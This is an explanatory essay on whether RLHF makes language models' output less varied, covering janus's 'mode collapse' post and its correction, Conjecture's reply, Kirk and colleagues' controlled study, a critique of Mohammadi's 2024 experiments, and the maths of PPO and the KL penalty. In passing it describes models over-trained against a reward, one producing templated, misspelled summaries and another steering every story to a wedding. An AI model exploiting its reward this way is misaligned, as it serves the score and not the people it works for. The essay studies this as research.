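# "Creativity Has Left the Chat": RLHF and the Loss of Output Diversity in Language Models

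## How RLHF came to be blamed for repetitive output, 2022 to 2023

AI chatbots tend to give much the same answer each time they are asked the same open question. In *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, Mohammadi (2024) compared two versions of Llama-2, an open language model from Meta. Meta trained the base model only to predict text, and trained the chat version further to act as an assistant. The chat version's output varied far less, which Mohammadi blamed on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers.

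The idea that RLHF makes output repetitive is older than Mohammadi's paper. It spread from a November 2022 blog post about a model that, it turned out, OpenAI had not trained with RLHF. By 2026 it had become a claim to cite in passing. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026), which addresses a different problem, states that reinforcement learning on preferences "consistently reduces generation diversity" and cites Mohammadi as part of the evidence.

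### Sampling, temperature and entropy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary (Llama-2 has 32,000). A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

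$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which the user sets. At $T = 1$, the software samples from the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and at $T = 0$ the software always picks the most likely one. Higher temperatures even out the probabilities, so unlikely tokens are picked more often.

Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability at one step. The formula is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, and the unit is the bit:

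- four possible tokens at 25% each: 2 bits;
- one token at 97% and three at 1% each: 0.24 bits.

When entropy is near zero at most steps, random sampling gives nearly the same text each time.

### From base model to assistant

A base model is trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This training favours probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs, so a prompt that could go in many directions should get a wide range of continuations. But a base model makes a poor assistant because, given a question, it may either answer it or continue with more questions, as if completing a quiz.

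Developers usually begin to fix this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they train the model to imitate example answers. RLHF commonly comes next. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The classic algorithm for that last step is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Left to itself this process can drift into text that scores well and reads badly, so developers subtract a penalty from the reward:

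$$R(x,y) = \mathrm{RM}(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)\big)$$

The first term is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second, the KL penalty, grows as the new model's probabilities move away from those of the SFT model it started from. A larger $\beta$ keeps the new model closer to the SFT model. Researchers call everything after the base model post-training. SFT and the reinforcement learning that follows it could each, in principle, narrow a model's output. Much of the early argument went wrong by overlooking that a comparison between a base model and a finished assistant cannot separate the two effects.

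### janus and text-davinci-002

The pseudonymous researcher janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse* in November 2022. "Mode collapse" already referred to a fault in generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that sometimes produces only the same few pictures. janus applied the term to text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, and compared that model with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model.

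The first example was the question "are bugs real?" At temperature 1, text-davinci-002 nearly always answered, in almost the same words, that there is no one answer to this question, and it often gave the next token a probability above 99%. It used the same template to answer "Are AIs real?" The base model's answers varied widely. janus first guessed that the fine-tuning data probably contained tactful answers to controversial questions and that the model had overlearned them.

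In a second case, janus had the model continue a "greentext", a terse kind of anecdote from the forum 4chan, told by a lawyer whom Google's chatbot LaMDA had supposedly hired. In sample after sample, the narrator walked out after a few lines. OpenAI's fine-tuning data probably contained few stories like this, so memorised examples were an unlikely cause of the repetition.

When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 leaned heavily towards 97. With other prompts, text-davinci-002 put between about 10% and 70% of its probability on a single number, usually 97, 33 or 42. People are also biased when asked for a random number, so janus tried prompts in which a fair die supplied the number, but the model's answers were still biased. The exception was a prompt that looked like a session in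 the programming language Python, where text-davinci-002 spread its probability more evenly than davinci did. Fine-tuning had therefore not simply erased the model's ability to produce a spread of numbers. The collapse depended on the prompt's format, and question-and-answer prompts were especially prone to it.

Readers suggested that all this amounted to a lower temperature, which the user could turn back up. When janus tried this, the answers to the bugs question barely changed at 1.4 and became incoherent at 1.9, though until they broke down they were still heading for the usual conclusion. A rough calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose one token holds 99.9% of the probability and 10,000 others, nearly all of them nonsense in context, share the last 0.1% equally. At temperature 1.4 the top token still gets 91%. At 1.9 it gets 33%, and two thirds of the draws land on nonsense. The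 sensible alternatives that a base model would have used are almost never drawn at either temperature.

janus's most influential test was to interfere with an answer partway. Working at temperature 0, janus took a finished answer about bugs, changed a few words in the middle and let the model continue from there. The new text accommodated the change for as long as grammar and sense required and then returned to the old ending, that it is up to the individual to decide. In one trial janus inserted a sentence about people who "naively believe mere shadows to be substance", and the final sentence still came out word for word the same. janus called these endings attractors, borrowing from the study of dynamical systems, where an attractor is a state that a system returns to after a push. janus had found none in the base model, even at low temperature. One altered answer did escape, and concluded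 that bugs are probably real.

These are good observations of one model by someone who had used it extensively. But they come from hand-picked prompts, without sample sizes or a systematic search for counterexamples, and janus presented them as an "infodump". The weakest part was the original title, "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF".

### The correction

On 19 November 2022 janus published *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, after several credible sources had told janus that text-davinci-002 was not an RLHF model. For months janus had discussed the model's oddities "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, many of whom were in a position to know otherwise, and nobody had objected. OpenAI had mentioned in a side note on its website that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different" method, but had not described it.

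OpenAI soon described the method, which it called FeedME. It was supervised fine-tuning on answers that people had written and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. The next release, text-davinci-003, did use RLHF. *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, published by Scale, a company that supplies training data, describes it as trained with PPO against a reward model.

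The correction did not fully rule out RLHF as a source of text-davinci-002's tendencies, because other models had written the top-rated outputs it was trained on. Jan Leike of OpenAI said those outputs came from a mix of earlier trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those earlier models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their tendencies by training on their outputs. Leike did not specify how OpenAI had trained the earlier models.

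janus thought that the link to RLHF survived on other evidence, and named two cases. The first came from OpenAI's research on summarising Reddit posts, where researchers had deliberately trained a model too hard against its reward model. Its summaries all followed one template, complete with misspellings such as "postponees" and a word that does not exist, "thoghtwise". The second was an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. A team there had accidentally over-trained a GPT model against a reward for positive sentiment, and from then on every story it wrote ended up at a wedding party. Usually the plot found its way there by reasonable steps. At least once the model broke off the story, inserted a section break and started a new one about a wedding.

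Both cases show that reinforcement learning taken too far can collapse a language model's output. But no company would ship either model, and the wedding model's reward was a sentiment score, a much cruder target than human comparisons of whole answers. It was still unclear whether ordinary RLHF had the same effect, and whether the effect was stronger than with SFT.

### The reply from Conjecture

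Conjecture itself published the first direct test, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, on 20 March 2023. It compared three OpenAI models, code-davinci-002 (which commenters identified as the true base model of the other two), text-davinci-002 (supervised fine-tuning) and text-davinci-003 (RLHF). On janus's random-number prompt, the RLHF model did not collapse onto 97. On another prompt, the base model had the lowest entropy of the three, and the models did not rank consistently across four prompts.

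The greentext also looked like weaker evidence against RLHF than before. With davinci, the old base model, the narrator left in six of ten completions, and three others got stuck repeating themselves. However, that run used temperature 0.3, which narrows any model's output, so its results are hard to compare with samples at temperature 1.

The post accepted that over-trained models have low entropy, and a late addition noted that OpenAI's new report on GPT-4 showed RLHF making that model's probabilities less reliable. But it argued that nobody had given a strong reason why RLHF should cause *more* collapse than plain fine-tuning. If anything, the KL penalty should keep an RLHF model's entropy close to that of its starting point, while SFT usually has no such penalty. The evidence on this side was also thin. It came from a handful of prompts, nearly all about random numbers, and an interface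 that returned probabilities for only some of the tokens.

The essayist Gwern Branwen, who had been writing poetry with GPT-3 models for years, was unpersuaded and replied in the comments on the post. Gwern had just spent an evening on waka, a form of classical Japanese verse, without getting one usable poem from text-davinci-003, while text-davinci-002 easily changed topic and even form. In the newsletter *March 2023 News* (2023), Gwern rated text-davinci-002 almost as creative as davinci and called ChatGPT "creatively useless". The RLHF model looked the least varied to a heavy user, but the entropy plots did not show this.

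Gwern argued that the plots measured the wrong thing, because token entropy measures only the uncertainty about the next token. A chess grandmaster facing a weak player may have several equally good moves at every turn, all of which lead to the same result. Similarly, a model can have many options for each word and still reach the same ending. Christiano's wedding stories all ended at a wedding, though their token entropy might well have been normal and their incidents varied. Gwern therefore proposed comparing whole samples by their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, computed so that similar texts lie close together. A model that kept making the same point in different words would produce a tight cluster.

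This is a sound objection to using entropy as the only measure. Text can have normal entropy and still lack variety, although low entropy at nearly every step does mean the text is repetitive. One of the people behind the Conjecture post replied that they had already tried the proposed remedy with OpenAI's embeddings, but had given up after finding large distances between completions that were plainly similar. Mohammadi's experiments the following year used both token entropy and embeddings.

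### The first controlled comparison

Commenters on janus's correction had asked for someone to train models by different methods on known data and compare them. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues did this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024), a paper from University College London, Meta and Oxford that first appeared in October 2023. It cites janus's post as the speculation it tests.

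The main experiment used summaries of Reddit posts. The team trained an SFT model from LLaMA 7B, Meta's base model with seven billion parameters, on about 120,000 posts with summaries. They trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons, then trained the SFT model further using PPO with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$ to get the RLHF model. A third method, best-of-16, sampled sixteen summaries from the unchanged SFT model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Including this method let the team separate the effect of having a reward model from the effect of training against it. They did not measure the base model's diversity, so the study shows how RLHF changed diversity after SFT, but not how SFT had already changed it.

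For the diversity test they took 500 posts and sampled sixteen summaries of each at temperature 1. *Per-input* diversity is the variety among the sixteen summaries of one post, averaged over all the posts. *Across-input* diversity takes one summary from each post and measures the variety of that collection, which would be low if the model wrote in one style or about one subject whatever it was given. They scored each in three ways:

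- **Wording.** The share of word sequences, from one to five words long, that are distinct, with a correction for length.
- **Meaning.** One minus the average similarity between the summaries' embeddings, which came from a tool called Sentence-BERT.
- **Logic.** A score from a model that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another; more contradictions count as more diversity.

With LLaMA, per-input diversity fell heavily from SFT to RLHF in wording and meaning, and the logic score hardly moved. The team repeated the summarisation work on OPT, an older family of Meta models, in five sizes. These are the scores for the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters:

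| Measure | Per input, SFT | Per input, RLHF | Across inputs, SFT | Across inputs, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Logic | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Sixteen identical summaries would score about 0.06 on wording, so the RLHF model, at 0.07, was writing practically the same summary every time, even on the setting meant to give variety. The four smaller OPT models scored between 0.13 and 0.16, which is still very low. Scores do not always fall this far in later models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that one assistant model's wording scores on the same Reddit task were 0.90 after SFT and 0.84 at the end of post-training.

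Kirk and colleagues describe their across-input result as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF causes mode collapse of the kind janus had suspected, where even changing the prompt does not bring real variety. But the gap in the across-input columns was small for LLaMA. For OPT, it was clear in the smallest model, where the meaning score fell from 0.73 to 0.63, and absent in the largest. There is strong evidence that RLHF made the model repeat itself when given the same post again, but much weaker evidence that it made summaries of different posts alike. The wedding-party kind of collapse did not appear.

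With LLaMA, best-of-16 matched or beat SFT on across-input diversity in wording and meaning, so using a reward model does not by itself explain even the small gap there. The team also tried four values of $\beta$, the KL penalty coefficient, from 0.01 to 1.0, and the larger ones gave *less* per-input diversity and generally worse summaries. This was surprising, because a stronger penalty should preserve more of the SFT model's variety if it acts as a brake. The result counts against the argument in the Conjecture post, at least for this task.

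RLHF reduced diversity but improved performance. With GPT-4 as judge, the RLHF model's summaries beat the human-written references more often than the SFT model's did, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which were absent from the fine-tuning. Both methods did worse on news than on Reddit posts, by about the same amount. RLHF also did better overall on the second task, following instructions, and its advantage was greatest on the hardest test, which used prompts that chain several steps together. Kirk and colleagues concluded that developers face a trade-off between generalisation and diversity, but did not claim that it is unavoidable.

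Later citations tend to omit the diversity result on the second task, instruction following. In initial experiments, the team found no meaningful difference in diversity between the SFT and RLHF models on this task, so the published diversity results cover only summarization. They suspected their measures, which suit outputs of about a sentence, because the instruction-following answers were longer, especially the RLHF model's. The training data may also explain the result. The instruction-following models came from an earlier project, AlpacaFarm, whose SFT model was trained to imitate answers from text-davinci-003, which was itself an RLHF model.

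## Mohammadi's three experiments, 2024

Marketers and business schools sometimes want many imaginary customers, for instance to train bank staff or to replace a written case study. A language model can write them all in a single response, but each new customer then depends on the ones before it, and a long list may not fit in the model's context (4,096 tokens for Llama-2, about six pages). Mohammadi, who works at Carnegie Mellon's business school, therefore preferred to generate customers one at a time, but those an assistant model produced this way were strikingly alike.

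Mohammadi suspected that RLHF reduces output diversity, and in June 2024 posted a paper comparing Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which Mohammadi calls the "aligned" model. The paper defines creativity as "syntactic" diversity (variety of words and sentence structures) and semantic diversity (variety of meanings, sentiments and ideas). A model that wrote varied nonsense would count as creative, because the definition doesn't include quality or originality.

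Mohammadi wrongly states in the abstract that the effect of RLHF on creativity in this sense "remains unexplored". Kirk and colleagues had measured variety of wording and meaning eight months earlier, and they cited papers from 2021 and 2022 that had found a loss of variety in particular settings. O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, call the lower diversity of instruction-tuned models a "well-known anecdotal observation". Mohammadi's own contributions were the marketing task and a version of janus's attractor test on a model that anyone can download.

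### How Meta trained the chat model

Mohammadi attributes the differences between the two models to RLHF, so it matters what else Meta did to the chat version. According to *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta began with SFT, first on public instruction data and then on 27,540 examples it had collected. Meta also gathered 1,418,091 human comparisons between pairs of answers and used them, together with public data, to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

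Several rounds of RLHF followed. Until the fourth version, Meta used only rejection sampling, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the model trains to imitate it. Meta then added PPO on top of rejection sampling. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated its own answers for rejection sampling. The smaller ones, including the 7B model in Mohammadi's experiments, trained on the answers selected from the largest model.

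The 7B chat model had therefore been trained on example answers, then on a bigger model's top-scoring answers, and then with PPO. Any of these steps could have narrowed its output, and comparing it with the base model doesn't show which of them did. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on small, curated datasets often makes a model overfit the dominant patterns and neglect rarer ones, even without reinforcement learning.

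The paper's subtitle, *The Price of Debiasing Language Models*, attributes the loss of diversity to debiasing in particular. But none of the three experiments measures how much training reduced bias or toxicity, and none separates the effects of Meta's safety training from those of the rest of the chat model's training.

Mohammadi also writes that Meta used "only 4,000 labels" for RLHF, and gives this as one reason the model might fail to learn a properly varied strategy. Meta actually used about 350 times as many comparisons. The 4,000 figure may come from Meta's human evaluation of the finished models, which used just over 4,000 prompts.

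The *Llama 2* paper also reports a diversity test. The Meta team took ten creative prompts, such as "Write a poem", and ten factual ones, such as a question about a capital city. They sampled 25 answers to each prompt at every temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1, and scored the answers with Self-BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences they share. On factual prompts, successive RLHF versions increasingly gave the same response, even at high temperature. On creative prompts, raising the temperature still produced variety, much as it did for the SFT model.

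Taken at face value, Meta's result weakens Mohammadi's argument, because it suggests that RLHF removed variety mainly where variety was of little use. But twenty prompts is a small sample, and Self-BLEU measures only variety in wording. The comparison also starts from the SFT model, so it would miss any variety lost during SFT.

Mohammadi set the temperature to 1 for both models, "for maximum response variation", though it can be set higher. When Meta drew between 10 and 100 answers from an RLHF model and kept the one with the highest reward, the best temperature was 1.2 to 1.3. A user who wanted variety from the chat model would probably set the temperature above 1.

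### Experiment 1: a hundred coffee drinkers

In the first experiment, each model generated profiles of 100 customers, including their name, gender, age, nationality, ethnicity and Myers-Briggs type (one of 16 personality types). The model also wrote each customer's review of an imaginary coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch and keeps the coffee warm while the owner is away.

| | Base model | Chat model |
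|---|---|---|
| First names | Wide variety | A few favourites, such as Emily and Samantha |
| Nationalities | Many, led by American, British and German | American, Chinese, a few Mexican |
| Ages | Under 10 to nearly 70 | 28 to 35, most often 32 |
| Personality types | 16 | 6 |
| Gender | About 80% male | Nearly all female |
| Average review length | 109 characters | 457 characters |
| Review sentiment, from −1 to +1 | −0.75 to +0.97 | Almost all near +1 |
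| Clusters of review sentences | 14 | 6 |

The top half of the table is the most convincing evidence in the paper. A hundred customers all aged between 28 and 35 are clearly a poor sample of coffee drinkers, even without a statistical test. The supposedly debiased model also produced almost no men, which makes "debiasing" seem an odd term.

It is unclear how far this generalises, because the experiment used only one prompt, which the paper does not print. According to a footnote, the prompt had to follow the chat template from the model's fine-tuning, which has no special meaning for a base model. Either both models received the template, which suited only one of them, or they received different prompts.

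In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024, last revised November 2026), Mohammadi found that invisible characters, blank lines or slight rewording could shift or even reverse the choices of simulated shoppers. Mohammadi acknowledges this "token noise" in the creativity paper, but says the paper is about the overall variety of the output, whichever names or nationalities come up. But variety can depend on the prompt too. janus's random numbers were heavily skewed in one format and fairly even in another. Testing several differently worded requests for a customer would have settled whether the narrow age range came from the model or the prompt.

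The base model's simulated customers are more varied, but not necessarily realistic. Some are children under ten, who are unlikely to buy coffee machines, and four in five are male. A company simulating its market needs customers in roughly the right proportions, and Mohammadi did not compare either model's customers with real people.

The results for the reviews are harder to interpret, because the chat model's reviews were four times as long. Mohammadi scored sentiment with VADER, a program that adds up the positive and negative words in a text and converts the total $x$ to a score between −1 and +1 using $x/\sqrt{x^2+15}$. A short review with a total of 3 scores 0.61, while a review four times as long in the same tone has a total of 12 and scores 0.95. Length alone therefore pushes cheerful reviews towards +1. The finding that customers in the chat model's reviews almost never complained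 still stands, because length would not explain it.

To find clusters, Mohammadi split the reviews into sentences, computed an embedding for each with Sentence-BERT, and grouped them with k-means, a method that divides points into a chosen number of groups. Mohammadi reported an "optimal" number of 14 clusters for the base model and 6 for the chat model, without explaining what made these numbers optimal. Long reviews have more room than the base model's short ones for stock parts, such as an opening about being a busy professional or a closing recommendation, and a sentence-by-sentence analysis will pick these out. Comparing whole reviews, cut to the same length, would have been fairer.

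Some of the base model's 14 clusters express much the same idea. Its sample sentences include "This product is great", "This machine is amazing!" and "This product is so cool!", each from a different cluster, and one cluster contains "This coffee machine is great" twice, with different punctuation. Mohammadi writes that the base model's clusters don't show the kind of repetitive patterns found in the chat model's, but these sentences look fairly repetitive. The chat model does seem worse, with "Highly recommend!" and "This machine is a game changer" recurring word for word, but the gap is smaller than the cluster counts of 14 and 6 suggest.

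### Experiment 2: Grace Hopper

The second experiment used a factual prompt to see how many ways a model could express the same information. Each model continued "Grace Hopper was" 200 times, for up to 128 tokens each. Hopper was a US Navy officer and computing pioneer.

Mohammadi converted each whole completion into an embedding of 384 numbers, then used t-SNE to plot the embeddings in two dimensions. The base model's completions were scattered, while the chat model's completions formed four separate groups, which Mohammadi describes as a biographical sketch, early life and career, a list of interesting facts, and her legacy. In the printed examples, each group has its own opening words, such as "born on" or "an American computer scientist", so the first few tokens may largely determine which group a completion falls into.

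A t-SNE map is good at keeping close neighbours together, but the gaps between groups do not reliably reflect real distances. The paper also reports the average similarity between completions, which was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the chat model. Mohammadi presents this as a measure of semantic similarity, but it comes from TF-IDF, which represents a text by the words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Two completions that make the same point in different words score low, so the figures show only that the chat model reused more of its vocabulary. Averaging the distances between Sentence-BERT embeddings, which Mohammadi had already computed, would have given a semantic score, as it did for Kirk and colleagues.

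Mohammadi describes the sample outputs as factually correct, but they contradict each other. One base completion sends Hopper to the "University of New York" and gives her a master's degree from Columbia, though she went to Vassar and then Yale. Another calls the Harvard Mark I computer the Mark II. The chat model also makes mistakes. It gives her birth date as 9 November 1906 in one sample and 9 December, the correct date, in another, and it places the development of the programming language COBOL in the Second World War, over a decade too early. Every invented detail makes a set of completions more diverse on these measures. Some of the base model's extra variety on a factual prompt may therefore be error, and the chat model's outputs may be similar partly because it sticks to the best-known facts. Meta had already reported that RLHF removes variety on factual prompts.

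Mohammadi then repeated janus's experiment of altering an answer partway. One of the chat model's usual completions began with Hopper's date and place of birth, followed by "She was". Mohammadi changed this to "She was not" and let the model continue. The next few tokens had low probabilities. Then the probabilities rose and the text returned to one of the model's four usual descriptions of her. Mohammadi calls these descriptions attractor states, and writes that the model seems to have "already decided what it is going to say".

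The demonstration is vivid, but it consists of a single edit to a single prompt, and the paper does not report how often the text returned to a familiar version. Some returns are also to be expected. For example, a sensible continuation of "Grace Hopper was born in New York City. She was not" might be "only a mathematician but also a naval officer", which leads back to the usual biography. Showing that the chat model is unusual would require making the same edit to the base model's text and counting the returns for both.

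Mohammadi writes that the base model has no similar attractors, even at low temperature, but shows no data for this. The claim closely follows janus's remark about davinci in *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Testing it would only have required turning the temperature down and sampling again.

The paper also cites janus's post as evidence that mode collapse persisted in GPT-3 models despite refinements to RLHF. But the post is mainly about text-davinci-002, which was not an RLHF model. Mohammadi lists March 2024 as the access date, sixteen months after janus's correction.

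### Experiment 3: Steve the CEO

For the last experiment, each model wrote 100 continuations of "Steve is the CEO of a startup company", up to 64 tokens long. At every step Mohammadi took the five most likely tokens and computed their entropy:

$$H_n = -\sum_{j=1}^{5} p_j \log_2 p_j$$

The average was 1.48 bits for the base model (standard deviation 0.17 across completions) and 0.96 bits for the chat model (standard deviation 0.12). The two models clearly differ on this prompt.

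The printed formula has a flaw, though. It uses the tokens' original probabilities without rescaling the top five to add up to 1. If a model gives 50 tokens 2% each, the full entropy is 5.64 bits, but the top five contribute only $5 \times 0.02 \times \log_2 50 = 0.56$ bits. That is below the chat model's average, even though the model is very unsure. Rescaling would give 2.32 bits, the maximum for five tokens, which is still well below the full entropy. Since the base model's probabilities are flatter than the chat model's, the formula probably understates the base model's entropy more. The real gap is therefore likely to be larger than the published one, and Mohammadi's conclusion about its direction still holds.

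Mohammadi's inference from the gap is less safe. Mohammadi argues that variety of meaning requires variety of tokens, and that the chat model, with its low entropy, is therefore "incapable of producing semantically diverse outputs". The premise is true in a weak sense, because two texts cannot differ in meaning unless they differ in some token. But even at 0.96 bits per token, 64 tokens carry about 61 bits, equivalent to a choice among $2^{61}$ equally likely texts, or more than two billion billion. Much of that variety may be trivial rewording, which was Gwern's objection to token entropy as a measure. But every story could also be different while average entropy stayed low, if a model chose Steve's industry and troubles almost at random in a few tokens and wrote the rest predictably. Measuring how much the 100 stories about Steve differed in meaning would have tested the claim directly,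 but the paper reports only their entropy.

### The advice to use base models

Mohammadi recommends base models where novelty matters, as in marketing and fiction, and aligned models where safety and consistency come first, as in customer support and content moderation. Because base models do not follow instructions reliably, Mohammadi expects prompt engineering (careful wording, examples and constraints that steer the output) to become more important.

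The experiments support this only in part. The base model's output was more varied in all three, but nobody rated the reviews, personas or biographies for quality, and marketers need advertisements to be good as well as varied. A fair trial would have compared a carefully prompted base model with a carefully prompted chat model, but Mohammadi gave neither much guidance. Mohammadi also ruled out the simplest remedy at the start, citing independence and length. That remedy was to ask the chat model for many customers in one prompt so that it could avoid repeating itself.

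Another possible remedy is to decide the customers' characteristics in advance and leave only their opinions to the model. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, did this with two newer assistants, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. They built 14,000 simulated respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and compared their answers to 15 questions about attitudes with those of the real participants. Ages and nationalities were as varied as in the real sample, but the opinions were still too uniform. Relative to the variance of the human answers, the profile accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's. The models' answers varied along about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for the human answers. Asking the same simulated person again added little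 of the missing variety.

Mohammadi's practical complaint about simulated customers therefore still applied to these models. Suchecki and Florès are more cautious about the cause. They had no base models for comparison, so they cite Kirk and colleagues' finding as a plausible reason for the uniformity but note that it does not establish that RLHF was responsible in the models they tested.

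## Why training on preferences narrows output: explanations from 2023 to 2026

Mohammadi attributes the chat model's repetitiveness to the way reinforcement learning updates a model after each answer, an idea from Turner and Einhorn's 2023 blog post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*. Most later papers instead cite the objective that developers set or the tastes of the people who compare answers. These explanations are largely compatible, and each suggests a different remedy.

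### Two names for a chatbot

PPO reinforces an answer according to its advantage rather than its raw reward. The advantage is the reward minus a value estimate, which is the reward the model can expect on that prompt. PPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In Mohammadi's example, a model naming a new chatbot can answer "Jeepiti", which has a reward of 1.0, or "Chats and Giggles", which has a reward of 0.4. The two answers are equally likely at first, and the value estimate starts at 0. After each answer, the algorithm adds the advantage to that answer's score (the $z$ in the softmax formula) and sets the value estimate to the latest reward.

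1. The model answers "Jeepiti". The advantage is 1.0 − 0 = 1.0, which raises the probability of "Jeepiti" to 73%. The value estimate becomes 1.0.
2. It answers "Chats and Giggles". The advantage is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, so "Jeepiti" rises to 83%. The value estimate becomes 0.4.
3. It answers "Chats and Giggles" again. The advantage is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, and nothing changes.
4. It answers "Jeepiti". The advantage is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, and "Jeepiti" rises to 90%.

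From then on, every switch between the names widens the gap between their scores by another 0.6. "Jeepiti" looks good whenever it follows the worse name, and the worse name looks bad whenever it follows "Jeepiti". The same modest difference in reward therefore counts again and again, and "Jeepiti" approaches 100%. (Mohammadi's table has two slips, neither of which affects the argument. It prints the second reward as 0.8, though the calculation uses 0.4, and it ends at 93% where the rule gives 90%.)

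According to a footnote, real PPO works differently and has safeguards, such as a limit on the size of each update. A commenter on the original post, which used "wedding" and "party" in place of the two names, raised a more basic objection. The value estimate fluctuates because the example resets it to the latest reward, and this fluctuation doesn't cause the collapse. The arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose the value estimate were always the true average reward, which is 0.7 at the start. "Jeepiti" would then have an advantage of +0.3 and "Chats and Giggles" −0.3, so trying either name would make "Jeepiti" more likely. The updates would shrink as "Jeepiti" became more common, but they would always favour it.

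Turner replied that fluctuation did cause the collapse in the toy example. That may be true of the example as he built it, but the better answer wins even without fluctuation. According to a footnote, he wrote the analysis believing that RLHF was responsible for mode collapse in language models, but later evidence persuaded him that it was less responsible than he had thought. Mohammadi's explanation, published a year after the post, does not mention this doubt.

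Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, put the commenter's point in general form. If training does nothing except maximise expected reward, the odds between two answers $i$ and $j$ change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $p$ is an answer's probability and $a$ its advantage. Because the probability multiplies the advantage, a common good answer gains faster than a rare one that is just as good. The paper calls collapse inevitable, even between answers with equal rewards. That needs a qualification: if every possible answer earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and the odds would stay put. The loop needs some worse answers to feed on, though in practice there are always plenty.

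Direct evidence also shows that output can narrow without a fluctuating value estimate. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a newer algorithm than PPO, has no running value estimate and instead compares each answer with the average of a group of answers to the same prompt. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, and the average number of distinct answers per prompt on a novelty test fell from 5.28 to 2.08.

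As a remedy, Turner and Einhorn proposed comparing each reward with the model's prediction for that particular answer. In the chatbot example, "Jeepiti" would gain 1.0 once and "Chats and Giggles" 0.4 once. After that, the predictions would match the rewards, and "Jeepiti" would stay at 65%. They tested this on a tiny model playing the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous moves. PPO immediately found the best strategy, alternating between cooperating and defecting. The altered version avoided settling on a single strategy, but its results varied between runs and seemed to drift towards random play. They did not run a comparison on language.

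Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by the answer's share of the current group, which cancels the advantage that common answers have. The probabilities then settle in proportion to the rewards, the outcome Mohammadi had called ideal: 71% for "Jeepiti" and 29% for "Chats and Giggles". On three kinds of puzzle with many valid solutions, ordinary GRPO found 16%, 32% and 10% of the solutions, while the corrected version found 44%, 90% and 61%. The method has to count how often each answer occurs, which is easy with puzzle solutions but hard with stories, because they are rarely identical. It also doesn't work directly with PPO, the algorithm in Mohammadi's account.

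### What the KL penalty allows

The chatbot example leaves out the KL penalty, which gives training a definite end point. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ the trained one and $r$ the reward. Now define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

with $Z$ chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to maximise then equals a constant, $\beta \log Z$, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. That divergence is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible model. It takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each by an exponential of the reward.

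For the two chatbot names, starting from equal odds, the results are:

| β | "Jeepiti" | "Chats and Giggles" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | practically 100% | about 1 in 10²⁶ |

Reward scales differ in practice, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. We therefore can't predict how sharp the resulting distribution should be from β alone, such as the 0.01 Meta used for the smaller Llama 2 models.

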